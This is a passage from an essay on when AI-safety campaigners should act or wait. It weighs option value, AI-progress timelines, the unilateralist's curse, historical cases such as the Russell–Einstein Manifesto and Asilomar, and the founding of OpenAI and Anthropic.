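Rozendal and colleagues also argue that strategy research is relatively safe because its recommendations are general and far from being put into practice. But this generality limits what the five campaigners can learn from it. A general finding that licensing sometimes helps would do little to help them tell a good licensing campaign from a bad one. The research isn't entirely safe either, as Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge. It can uncover dangerous ideas, confuse important people or waste money. It can also exaggerate the uncertainty, which holds back careful people while careless ones take the lead.

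Besides a year of study or a national campaign, the group could run a small trial. Schubert and Garfinkel recommend testing a strategy on a small scale as well as researching it, and putting more into both when the strategy would be hard to reverse. Suppose a three-month trial in one town gives the right answer 70% of the time and keeps 95% of the payoffs. If the harm is permanent, the trial is worth about 2.95, less than the 3.52 from a year of good study. But if waiting a full year loses 1 and waiting three months loses a quarter of that, the trial comes out slightly ahead, by about 2.70 to 2.52. This assumes that the trial does no damage, which is less certain if a national broadcaster covers it.

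### How much of the value survives a year's delay?

The example assumes a campaign keeps 80% of its value if it starts a year late. One way to judge that figure is to suppose the campaign can do good only until some deadline, perhaps when AI systems take over most AI research, and that its value is proportional to the time left. A year's delay then keeps 80% of the value if the deadline is five years away, half if it is two years away, and nothing if it is one year away. With two years left and permanent harm, waiting for the better study is still better than campaigning now, with a value of 2.2, but waiting for the weaker one is not, with a value of 0.9.

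So the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's original chart, the time horizons of leading models doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

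That doesn't mean a campaign loses seven-eighths of its value in a year. Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't even equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth rate seems solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

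A second METR report is easier to connect with a deadline because it compares the present pace with an earlier one. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

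If the estimate is right and holds for the whole industry, a deadline that would have been five years away at the old pace is now two and a half years away, and a year's delay leaves 60% of the campaign's value instead of 80%. If the harm is permanent, waiting is then worth 2.64 for the better study and 1.08 for the weaker one. With the weaker study, a loss of 0.1 during the wait would be enough to favour acting.

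Some forecasters would leave the group even less time. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, including a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted, after METR's report on Anthropic, that this would probably happen in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is the deadline, a year of study would use up nearly all the remaining time. However, even the most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and forecasts that moved so far after one report could move again.

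Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts are far too aggressive. He compares them with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give a task length 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do months of messy work unaided. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because models that fail at many long tasks could still speed up a laboratory by doing shorter ones. But a campaigner who agrees with Naam will expect a later deadline, and so expect to lose less by waiting.

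AI might also help with the study. If it could do a year of strategy research in a month, the wait could be much shorter. There is little sign of this yet. Newsroom America reports that METR, for its November update, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether licensing is the right demand seems closer to these tasks than to writing software, so AI is probably shortening the time available faster than it is speeding up the research.

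Rozendal and colleagues accept that the sooner human-level AI is likely to arrive, the stronger the case for acting on current best guesses. Writing years before these estimates, they were reluctant to act on theirs because they were very unsure about timelines and thought hasty measures, such as "raising the alarm without nuance", often do long-term harm. Their reluctance is harder to justify now, though the risk of such harm remains.

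The pace of AI progress hardly affects what some campaigns gain or lose by waiting. If parliament votes on licensing next month, a campaign about that vote will be worthless in a year even if AI stops improving tomorrow. And if public concern about AI keeps growing, a campaign might achieve more next year than it would now, in which case more than 100% of its value would survive the delay.

### Is the point about option value a tautology?

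One reader of Schubert and Garfinkel complained that their title was hard to disagree with because it was "pretty tautological". That is fair about the title, since the option of going back is obviously worth less when going back is hard. The reader also complained more broadly that abstract analysis of this kind rarely changes what people do, and that the movement had a greater need for project proposals and reviews of the evidence.

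Another reader thought the warning was timely because well-known effective altruists had recently supported Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the campaign to prevent Brexit. One could not tell from the definition whether that was a mistake, but the definition did give a reason to ask what it would take for the movement to become non-partisan again.

A group can't tell when to act from expected value alone. Suppose that, instead of campaigning, the group could give a private briefing that is certain to be worth 1, the same as the campaign's expected value today. The group has nothing to learn about the briefing, which would be worth only 0.8 in a year, so it should give the briefing now. But it should put off the campaign if the harm would be permanent, the better study is available and little would be lost in the interim.

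A sceptic can use the calculation to test a proposal to wait. Someone who wants to postpone the campaign should be able to say what question the year of study would answer and which answer would stop the campaign. If they can't, the study is no better than the coin toss in the table.

Schubert and Garfinkel conclude that if a social movement keeps getting the chance to take a step that is hard to reverse, and the probability that it does so never falls below some minimum, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. With a 5% chance each year, the probability is about 64% after 20 years and 92% after 50.

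The same arithmetic applies to a field in which any group can launch a campaign without asking the others. If there is a 30% chance each year that another group launches a similar licensing campaign, there is a 51% chance that one will start within two years, whatever the five campaigners do. Their restraint then protects the field from a bad campaign only if other groups hold back too.

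## Would a general rule of restraint have made history better?

80,000 Hours warns about the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person in a field takes a step that everyone else has rejected. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how it arises.

In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. If they publish, someone could use the discovery to make a weapon, but others could start preparing defences. Most of the scientists think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and reveals the discovery at a conference.

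The scientists in this story all want the same thing, and none of them is selfish or unusually careless, yet the least worried of them decides for everyone. Defenders of the strict version need a reason to expect well-meant action to do more harm than well-meant inaction. The curse seems to give them one without requiring them to claim that harm counts for more than benefit.

### How the curse works

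The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Bidders guess what an item is worth, and the highest guess wins. If the average guess is about right, the winner has paid too much.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a step has a true value, which may be positive or negative. Each person estimates that value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero.

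Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should take the step. One person acting alone takes it only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If N people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.84^N.

The chance that a group will do the wrong thing is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 97% for twenty, even though each person is usually right and their errors aren't biased in either direction.

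The curse is strongest for steps that are only slightly bad. With five people, a step worth −0.5 goes ahead 84% of the time, and a step worth −2 only 11%. So a disastrous campaign should be fairly rare, because even most enthusiasts would see that it was a bad idea. But this depends on the size of their errors in predicting its effects, which could be much larger than the model assumes if the campaign is unprecedented.

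The calculation also assumes that people make errors independently. Campaigners who read the same essays and consult the same colleagues will tend to make the same mistakes. If they shared every error, the chance of a mistaken launch would stay at 16% no matter how many campaigners there were.

One remedy is to act only on estimates that are well above zero. If the true values of possible steps are also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of taking a step worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but increases the chance of missing a step worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%.

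### When anyone can block

Now suppose the step is worth +1, and it goes ahead only if all five people agree. Each has a 16% chance of thinking it harmful, so at least one blocks it 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues include this case in their definition of the curse. They give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who could have left the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Another example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes serve national interests, but some may reflect an honest belief that the resolution would do harm. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

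The table compares several ways for five people to decide, with the same errors as before.

| How the five decide | Chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a step worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone can act alone, but only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 3% |
| One person decides for everyone | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Anyone can block | 0.01% | 58% |

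The model therefore counts against any rule that lets a single outlier decide, including a veto. If Orpheus's trip to Washington was worth +1 and each of the 10 to 20 advisers had a veto, the chance that at least one of them would have stopped it ranges from 82% with 10 advisers to 97% with 20. 80,000 Hours' standard is less extreme because it requires a significant minority to object, but if three objections out of fifteen were enough, the advisers would still have had about a 43% chance of stopping a good trip.

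### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. It tells people who are acting for the common good to become less likely to take a step alone, or to block one alone, until the group no longer has a bias in either direction. They describe three ways to follow it:

- People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This is sometimes impractical, and they may still disagree afterwards.
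- Each person can lower their own estimate to allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic member of the group.
- People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though it wouldn't protect the group from that person's mistakes.

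This principle is quite different from the strict version of the deliberation argument. Regardless of how clear the strategy seems, a campaigner should go ahead if they expect most informed colleagues to approve, even if a few object, and hold back if they expect most to disapprove.

Deciding who should vote is harder. If only people able to launch a campaign can vote, the result may lean towards launching one, because people who thought campaigning was harmful never learned how to do it. A campaign for a national law also affects millions of people who could not have launched it.

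### Can people reason their way out?

Someone who lowers their estimate to allow for their own optimism runs into a puzzle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains it using a simplified version of the HIV example, in which publication is either good or bad, with equal odds at the start.

A scientist who favours publication knows that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others presumably all thought publishing was a bad idea, so she should keep quiet. But the others can reason the same way. If they would keep quiet whatever they thought, she can't learn anything from their silence and should trust her own judgement.

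*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that the scientists can escape this circle if each one who favours publication leaves the decision partly to chance. Suppose there are 15 scientists, each is right 75% of the time, and they consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. Each scientist who favours publication should then publish with a probability of about 15%. If publication is harmful, it happens about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they each follow their own impression. Adding more scientists hardly changes the 43%. A majority vote gets the answer wrong only about 2% of the time.

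Hardly anyone chooses this way in real life. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on such choices, with participants who included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back from a step that looked good.

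The first tendency was usually stronger, and people acted too often. The excess was smaller when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. AI safety in its early years fit both conditions fairly well, so the curse may have been weaker there than the simple model predicts.

### How the principle does against history

If the principle of conformity improves decisions, it should have improved past ones. Bostrom and colleagues write that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if everyone had followed it, because people whom most of their contemporaries opposed often started what we now call progress.

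They also give examples where restraint would have been better. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit more openly that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun. They call this "embarrassing". In a footnote, they suggest that the principle may not apply to Galileo, because it is unclear whether many other people could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

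The draft contrasts modern science with "Galileo's time", but the version published in 2016 refers to the period before the Enlightenment and doesn't mention Galileo. Both versions include the general admission that the principle might not have helped.

The draft offers three replies, and the published version keeps two of them. One is that successful mavericks may be rarer than failed ones but more spectacular, so people remember Galileo and forget the cranks. This is plausible, but people also overlook the failures of restraint, since few will ever hear of a good project that its founder dropped because a colleague objected.

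The other surviving reply is that two biases may have offset each other. If scholars in past centuries deferred too much to authority, the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, and removing only the curse would have made things worse.

The reply that appears only in the draft is that people were lucky. A gambler can make an irrational bet and still win. Winning such bets for centuries seems unlikely, but the draft's answer is that the bets may not have been separate. If scientists and inventors were all in effect betting that new knowledge would turn out well, they needed to be lucky only once.

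These replies imply different advice for the five campaigners. If past mavericks were merely lucky, the group should conform. If the mavericks made up for too much deference, the group needs to know whether people in AI safety still defer too much. Orpheus and 80,000 Hours both worry about too much caution, but these are impressions, and nobody has measured the bias.

Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them, the majority would have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that he could have imagined a wider vote that included outsiders.

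This may allow for Ellsberg's leak, but it makes the principle much less useful, because whoever chooses the voters can often choose the result. The five campaigners might lose a vote among AI strategists but win one among the general public, and the principle doesn't specify which vote they should imagine.

### Is acting alone usually a good thing?

David Hornbein, a critic of the principle, thinks that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm. His examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery in the United States. He also argues that the pressures against acting alone are as real now as in the past. People conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends, and worry about losing funding or promotion. A general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle. He wants people who oppose a project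 to explain what specific harm it would do.

The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. They are all successes, so they may show only that people remember successes better than failures. The principle also applies only among people who are trying to serve the common good. Tubman and Schindler did not share the aims of slaveholders and Nazis, so the principle would not have required them to defer.

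Hornbein's advice does not depend on his examples, though. It suits the weighted version well because a group can only weigh a harm that somebody has specified.

Other critics accept the theory but doubt that it matters everywhere. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often catch the mistakes of overoptimistic people. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many rounds of testing will follow. He thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with small risks of disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He places future AI in all three groups.

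That is a good reason for AI companies to be careful about what they build, but it applies less well to campaigners. A licensing bill has to get through parliament, where opponents will look for its faults, so others have a chance to correct the campaigners' mistakes. However, no similar process protects the field's reputation from a disastrous television interview.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

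The philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement on nuclear weapons in London on 9 July 1955. It is a closer comparison than the cases of Galileo and Ellsberg, who were not running safety campaigns. Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories warned that the hydrogen bomb threatened the future of humanity, and called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully and on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

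Several of the scientists whom Russell approached refused to sign. Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, collected their reasons from Russell's letters:

- Niels Bohr asked what new information the statement could contain, and whether it might weaken a United Nations conference planned for that summer.
- Homi Bhabha, an Indian physicist, did not want to commit himself before his group had finished studying the effects of nuclear weapons.
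- Lord Adrian, a British physiologist, was helping official bodies to investigate the risks of bomb tests and wanted to remain an impartial adviser.
- Manne Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, expected little practical effect, and expected harm if the Soviet side used the statement as propaganda.
- Otto Hahn was preparing a similar declaration with Max Born and thought that signing alongside Communists would damage it.
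- Wolfgang Pauli doubted that scientists alone could influence governments, or that enough of them would agree.

People make most of these objections to AI safety campaigns today. Bhabha wanted to finish the research first, Adrian wanted to protect his credibility, and Siegbahn feared that one side would take over the issue. Nobody could have shown in 1955 that these three were wrong. Under the strict version, Russell would have had to keep quiet, and if each scientist he approached had held a veto, any one of these refusals would have stopped him. We can't tell how a majority vote would have gone, because Russell chose whom to ask.

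Some of the fears came true. The organisers invited 64 scientists to the conference the statement had called for, but only 30 accepted. Some of the others refused because they suspected political bias. The first meeting took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, with 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman who had offered money after reading the Manifesto, paid for it. The distrust lasted until after a meeting in Moscow in 1960. Alexander Haddow, a British scientist who had refused to sign, stood by his decision but wrote to Russell that he wondered whether he had failed in his duty.

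The conferences continued, and many people think they did a lot of good. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, written for the archive that holds Russell's papers, credits them with a crucial role in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the Manifesto and helped organise the first meeting. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1995) describes the Manifesto as the foundation of the conferences.

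Historians are more cautious. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call the conferences' influence on governments a "thorny question" and think much of the history still needs detailed study, though they cite scholars who think the conferences helped to shape the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The conferences might also have happened without the Manifesto. In Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*, Rotblat recalls that he and a colleague began planning a meeting with Soviet scientists soon after Stalin died in 1953. By 1955 they had an agenda, though the conference was "still merely a glint in our eyes". If Russell had waited, the world might have lost only a few years of meetings. Rotblat nevertheless credits Russell with starting the movement.

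Russell spent about six months on the project after a radio broadcast in December 1954. During that time he gave up a plan to work through neutral governments and looked for signatories with opposing political views, so that neither side could easily dismiss the statement. He also thought scientists should explain what nuclear war would do and leave the politics of preventing it to others. He deliberated about how to act, and then acted while many of the doubts remained.

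Rotblat had relied on his own judgement once before, with a very different result. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could lead to an enormous explosion. He kept this to himself until war broke out, then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think his disclosure set off the British atomic bomb project, and Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. If he had followed a general rule of restraint, he would have kept quiet in 1939, but he also would not have signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in 1955.

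### The Asilomar conference

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They did not know how dangerous the research was. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the pause held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing the work.

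James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a pause but argued at the conference against further restrictions. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

Asilomar looks like a success for restraint. Any laboratory could have gone ahead with a risky experiment, and the most optimistic one probably would have. Bostrom and colleagues use it as an example of how a group can overcome the unilateralist's curse by creating a new way to decide together.

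But the call for a pause was also a high-profile action. The scientists made it before they knew whether the research was dangerous, and they might have frightened the public into opposing useful work for decades. Under the strict version, they would have had to study the question quietly before announcing anything. Instead they announced a pause that would last until they had met to discuss the risks.

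The comparison with the licensing campaign is imperfect because the microbiologists were restricting their own work. They understood the experiments and could pause them by agreeing among themselves. The five campaigners want to restrict companies that may refuse, so they can't expect to reach agreement as easily.

### Advocacy for digital minds

Some people now apply the curse to campaigns on behalf of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might deserve moral consideration for their own sake. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes ten hypothetical organisations that all want to prevent the mistreatment of such systems. Each is right 90% of the time in difficult cases. AI companies announce a new design that is more likely to produce systems that deserve moral consideration, and the organisations must decide whether to make the subject a national political issue.

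If the ten organisations wait, the science will improve and governments will probably adopt better policies, but perhaps too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Waiting is the right choice in this example, and nine of the organisations realise this, but the tenth starts the political fight anyway.

If ten organisations each have a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 65%. If checking their own reasoning and one another's cuts each organisation's error rate to 3%, the chance falls to about 26%. It would also fall to about 26% if the error rate stayed at 10% but an organisation needed one partner before it could start.

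The article also argues that an organisation that acts long before the others would has some evidence that it is acting too early, so it should lean towards a later date. This is close to a general argument for deliberating first, but it assumes that the others would act at about the right time. If they are all delaying for the same reason, an organisation learns much less from being the first to move.

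The example also assumes that waiting is correct. Suppose instead that a political campaign now would prevent a great deal of suffering, and that the ten organisations have agreed to act only if all agree. The chance that at least one wrongly objects is again about 65%. The article notes that freedom to act alone and a requirement of consensus are "two sides of the same coin", and that acting alone can be beneficial when the harm is small and easy to reverse. Its advice to consult others and look for errors is useful whether the group is about to act too early or too late, but leaning towards a later date, as it also advises, helps only if acting too early is the more likely or more serious mistake.

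## Would the argument have ruled out the AI safety initiatives that mattered?

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the Asilomar pause concerned other technologies. To support their charge about AI safety, critics need an initiative from that field that the deliberation argument would have ruled out, given what people knew at the time, and that left things better on balance than they would have been without it.

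A single good initiative that the strict version would have forbidden does not refute it, because any rule forbids some things that would have turned out well. Speed limits, for example, delay many drivers who would have arrived safely anyway. Critics of the strict version have to show that the good done by the initiatives it would have forbidden outweighs the harm done by others it would have forbidden.

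It is harder to show that the weighted version of the argument proves too much, because critics must establish that a fair weighing at the time would have favoured waiting. Even careful weighing will lose some good projects, as it sometimes does in the worked example.

The obvious candidates for initiatives that mattered are the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, and California's SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53.

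### OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence.

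OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Its announcement, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, called for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". Altman had also planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email that OpenAI later published.

The founders had spent six and a half months on this, about as long as Russell spent on his manifesto. In June 2015 Altman suggested that a letter about regulation should wait until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed, so they postponed the advocacy and went ahead with building AI.

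The best-known early warning, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), appeared six days after OpenAI's launch. It imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. The essay grants that if AI improved slowly and were easy to control, openness would be useful because it would keep any single company from gaining too much power, but it argues that nobody should bet on those conditions.

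In January 2016 someone sent Musk the essay. He forwarded it to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. Sutskever wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science, and Musk agreed.

That reply does not deal with a second warning. Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that OpenAI's existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. A laboratory with a close rival may not dare to stop and check its work, as it could with a comfortable lead. OpenAI could not end this rivalry as easily as it could stop publishing its research.

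Hoffman reported that nobody he had asked in the AI risk community would defend OpenAI's original design as their own opinion. His foresight had limits, though, since he thought it more likely that neither laboratory was doing work relevant to superintelligence, in which case OpenAI would do harm mainly by drawing money and attention away from safety research.

The strict version would have required the founders to wait, because they were creating a highly visible organisation that might do lasting harm and they had not settled their strategy. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in a draft answer to a magazine's fact checker that he would not claim to have all the answers.

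The weighing is less clear. Altman argued that waiting would do harm in the interim, because Google would keep going while he deliberated. Musk took this seriously and thought DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years was probably above 10%. The founders should have weighed this against the danger of starting a race.

They could also have learned something quickly by consulting more widely. The objection to openness appeared less than a week after the plan became public, so a few weeks of consultation would probably have brought it out before the launch. But secrecy did have a purpose, since Altman had heard on launch day that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone he had recruited.

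That episode is the first sign of the rivalry Hoffman feared. OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch, and two months later Musk was calling for a "high sense of urgency". The emails show a race for researchers, but not how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of it.

The founders' safeguards changed as OpenAI grew. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) describes a restructuring that ended the non-profit board's sole control of the for-profit arm. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI finished turning itself into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit kept a stake of about 26%, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

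Musk had sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying their shared vision of a non-profit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the court dismissed his claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the founders had broken a binding promise.

### Anthropic

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as another laboratory that would put safety first. They could learn from OpenAI's history, including their own work there. Several had worked out the "scaling laws", which showed that AI systems improve predictably with size, and the same team had led the training of GPT-3.

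Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' answer to the charge that they were speeding up the race. They argue that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. They add that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence, which probably requires having such a model.

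The founders acknowledge that safety research could bring forward the release of dangerous technology, but they weigh this against the risk that too much caution will leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the best ones. As evidence of restraint, they say they trained the first version of their model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it, and that they generally do not publish work that makes AI more capable.

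The strict version would have forbidden founding Anthropic too, and more firmly than it would have forbidden founding OpenAI, because people had already seen what could go wrong with one attempt at a safety-minded laboratory. Under the weighted version, the founders' best point is that desk research could not have answered their questions. If so, waiting a year would have taught them little.

But this reasoning also proves too much. Any company could use it to justify building the most dangerous system, on the grounds that somebody needs to study it. To avoid this, the founders have to show that the benefit of what they learn outweighs the harm of adding to the race. In a reply to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader who otherwise found the position cogent asked how likely the plan was to accelerate the race and how bad that would be.

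Useful safety work could add to the danger. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, includes Wei Dai's argument that companies and governments will hold back a system while it has obvious safety problems, so solving those problems brings its release forward and leaves less time to find the hidden ones.

Holden Karnofsky makes the strongest case for the laboratories in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and now works at Anthropic. As disclosed in the interview, he has a big financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president and a co-founder.

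He denies that AI companies are stuck in a race they would all like to leave. He says too many of them do not believe in the risks and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance to win. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly.

Karnofsky's defence concerns leaving the race in 2025. It applies less well to starting a second laboratory in 2015, when one company had a clear lead and far less money was involved. Anthropic joined a race that was already under way, so the defence applies better to Anthropic than to OpenAI.

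Competition seems to have weakened Anthropic's commitments as well. In 2023 the company planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that the company has since rewritten its pledge and would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. The founders could reply that a lab that stops alone loses its influence and barely slows the others, which may be true but was also true when they made the promise.

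Many people in AI safety think the two laboratories sped up the race. If they did, and if the safety research does not make up for it, restraint would have prevented that damage. This helps the strict version only a little, because a rule that forbids nearly everything will forbid some mistakes. It helps the weighted version more, because someone comparing the options carefully in 2015 would have judged that the founders could later change their policy of openness but could not undo the creation of a new competitor, and both judgments turned out to be right.

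### The March 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its letter the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Musk and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

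Three months earlier Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had collected the reasons that people in AI safety gave for not attempting anything like this:

- It would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would get there first.
- AI researchers were friends of the safety community, and campaigning against their work would betray them.
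- Hardly anyone could persuade AI professors that the risk was real, let alone the rest of humanity.
- Regulators did not understand advanced AI and would regulate it badly.
- A delay would achieve little, or would make later progress more sudden.

Grace thought many of these reasons were at least partly wrong. She pointed out that people already hold back valuable technologies over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research. She did not have a strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI. Her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to think about it properly before dismissing it.

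Her complaint is awkward for defenders of deliberation. People in her part of the field had spent years discussing strategy while treating one of the main strategies as not worth discussing. Waiting gave them time to study that strategy, but they mostly didn't study it.

The strict version rules the letter out, since even the person arguing for this kind of action was unsure about it. The weighted version is more favourable. Careful companies would fall behind only if they paused and the others did not, since a pause by everyone would leave the order of the competitors roughly the same. Even then, the letter asked for a pause of months rather than years, though a breach with AI researchers could have lasted longer.

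But interest in AI was unusually high that spring, so a year's delay might have greatly reduced the letter's effect. The organisers also could not have learned from any study how the laboratories would respond to a public request.

A few more days of preparation would still have been worthwhile, because better checks would have prevented the false signatures that the organisers had to remove soon after publication. Such problems justify deliberating about how to publish a letter, but they are a poor reason to delay it for a year.

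No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The people who called the letter futile were therefore right about its main request.

There is less evidence of the feared breach. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on extinction risk alongside Bengio and Russell. The failure also did not stop the organisers from asking for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an appeal for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

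The letter clearly meets the critics' first condition. It is doubtful that it meets the second, because it is hard to say what the letter achieved. Public concern grew that spring, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people anyway.

### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit Orpheus was working with at the time, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three laboratories signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most influential researchers in modern AI.

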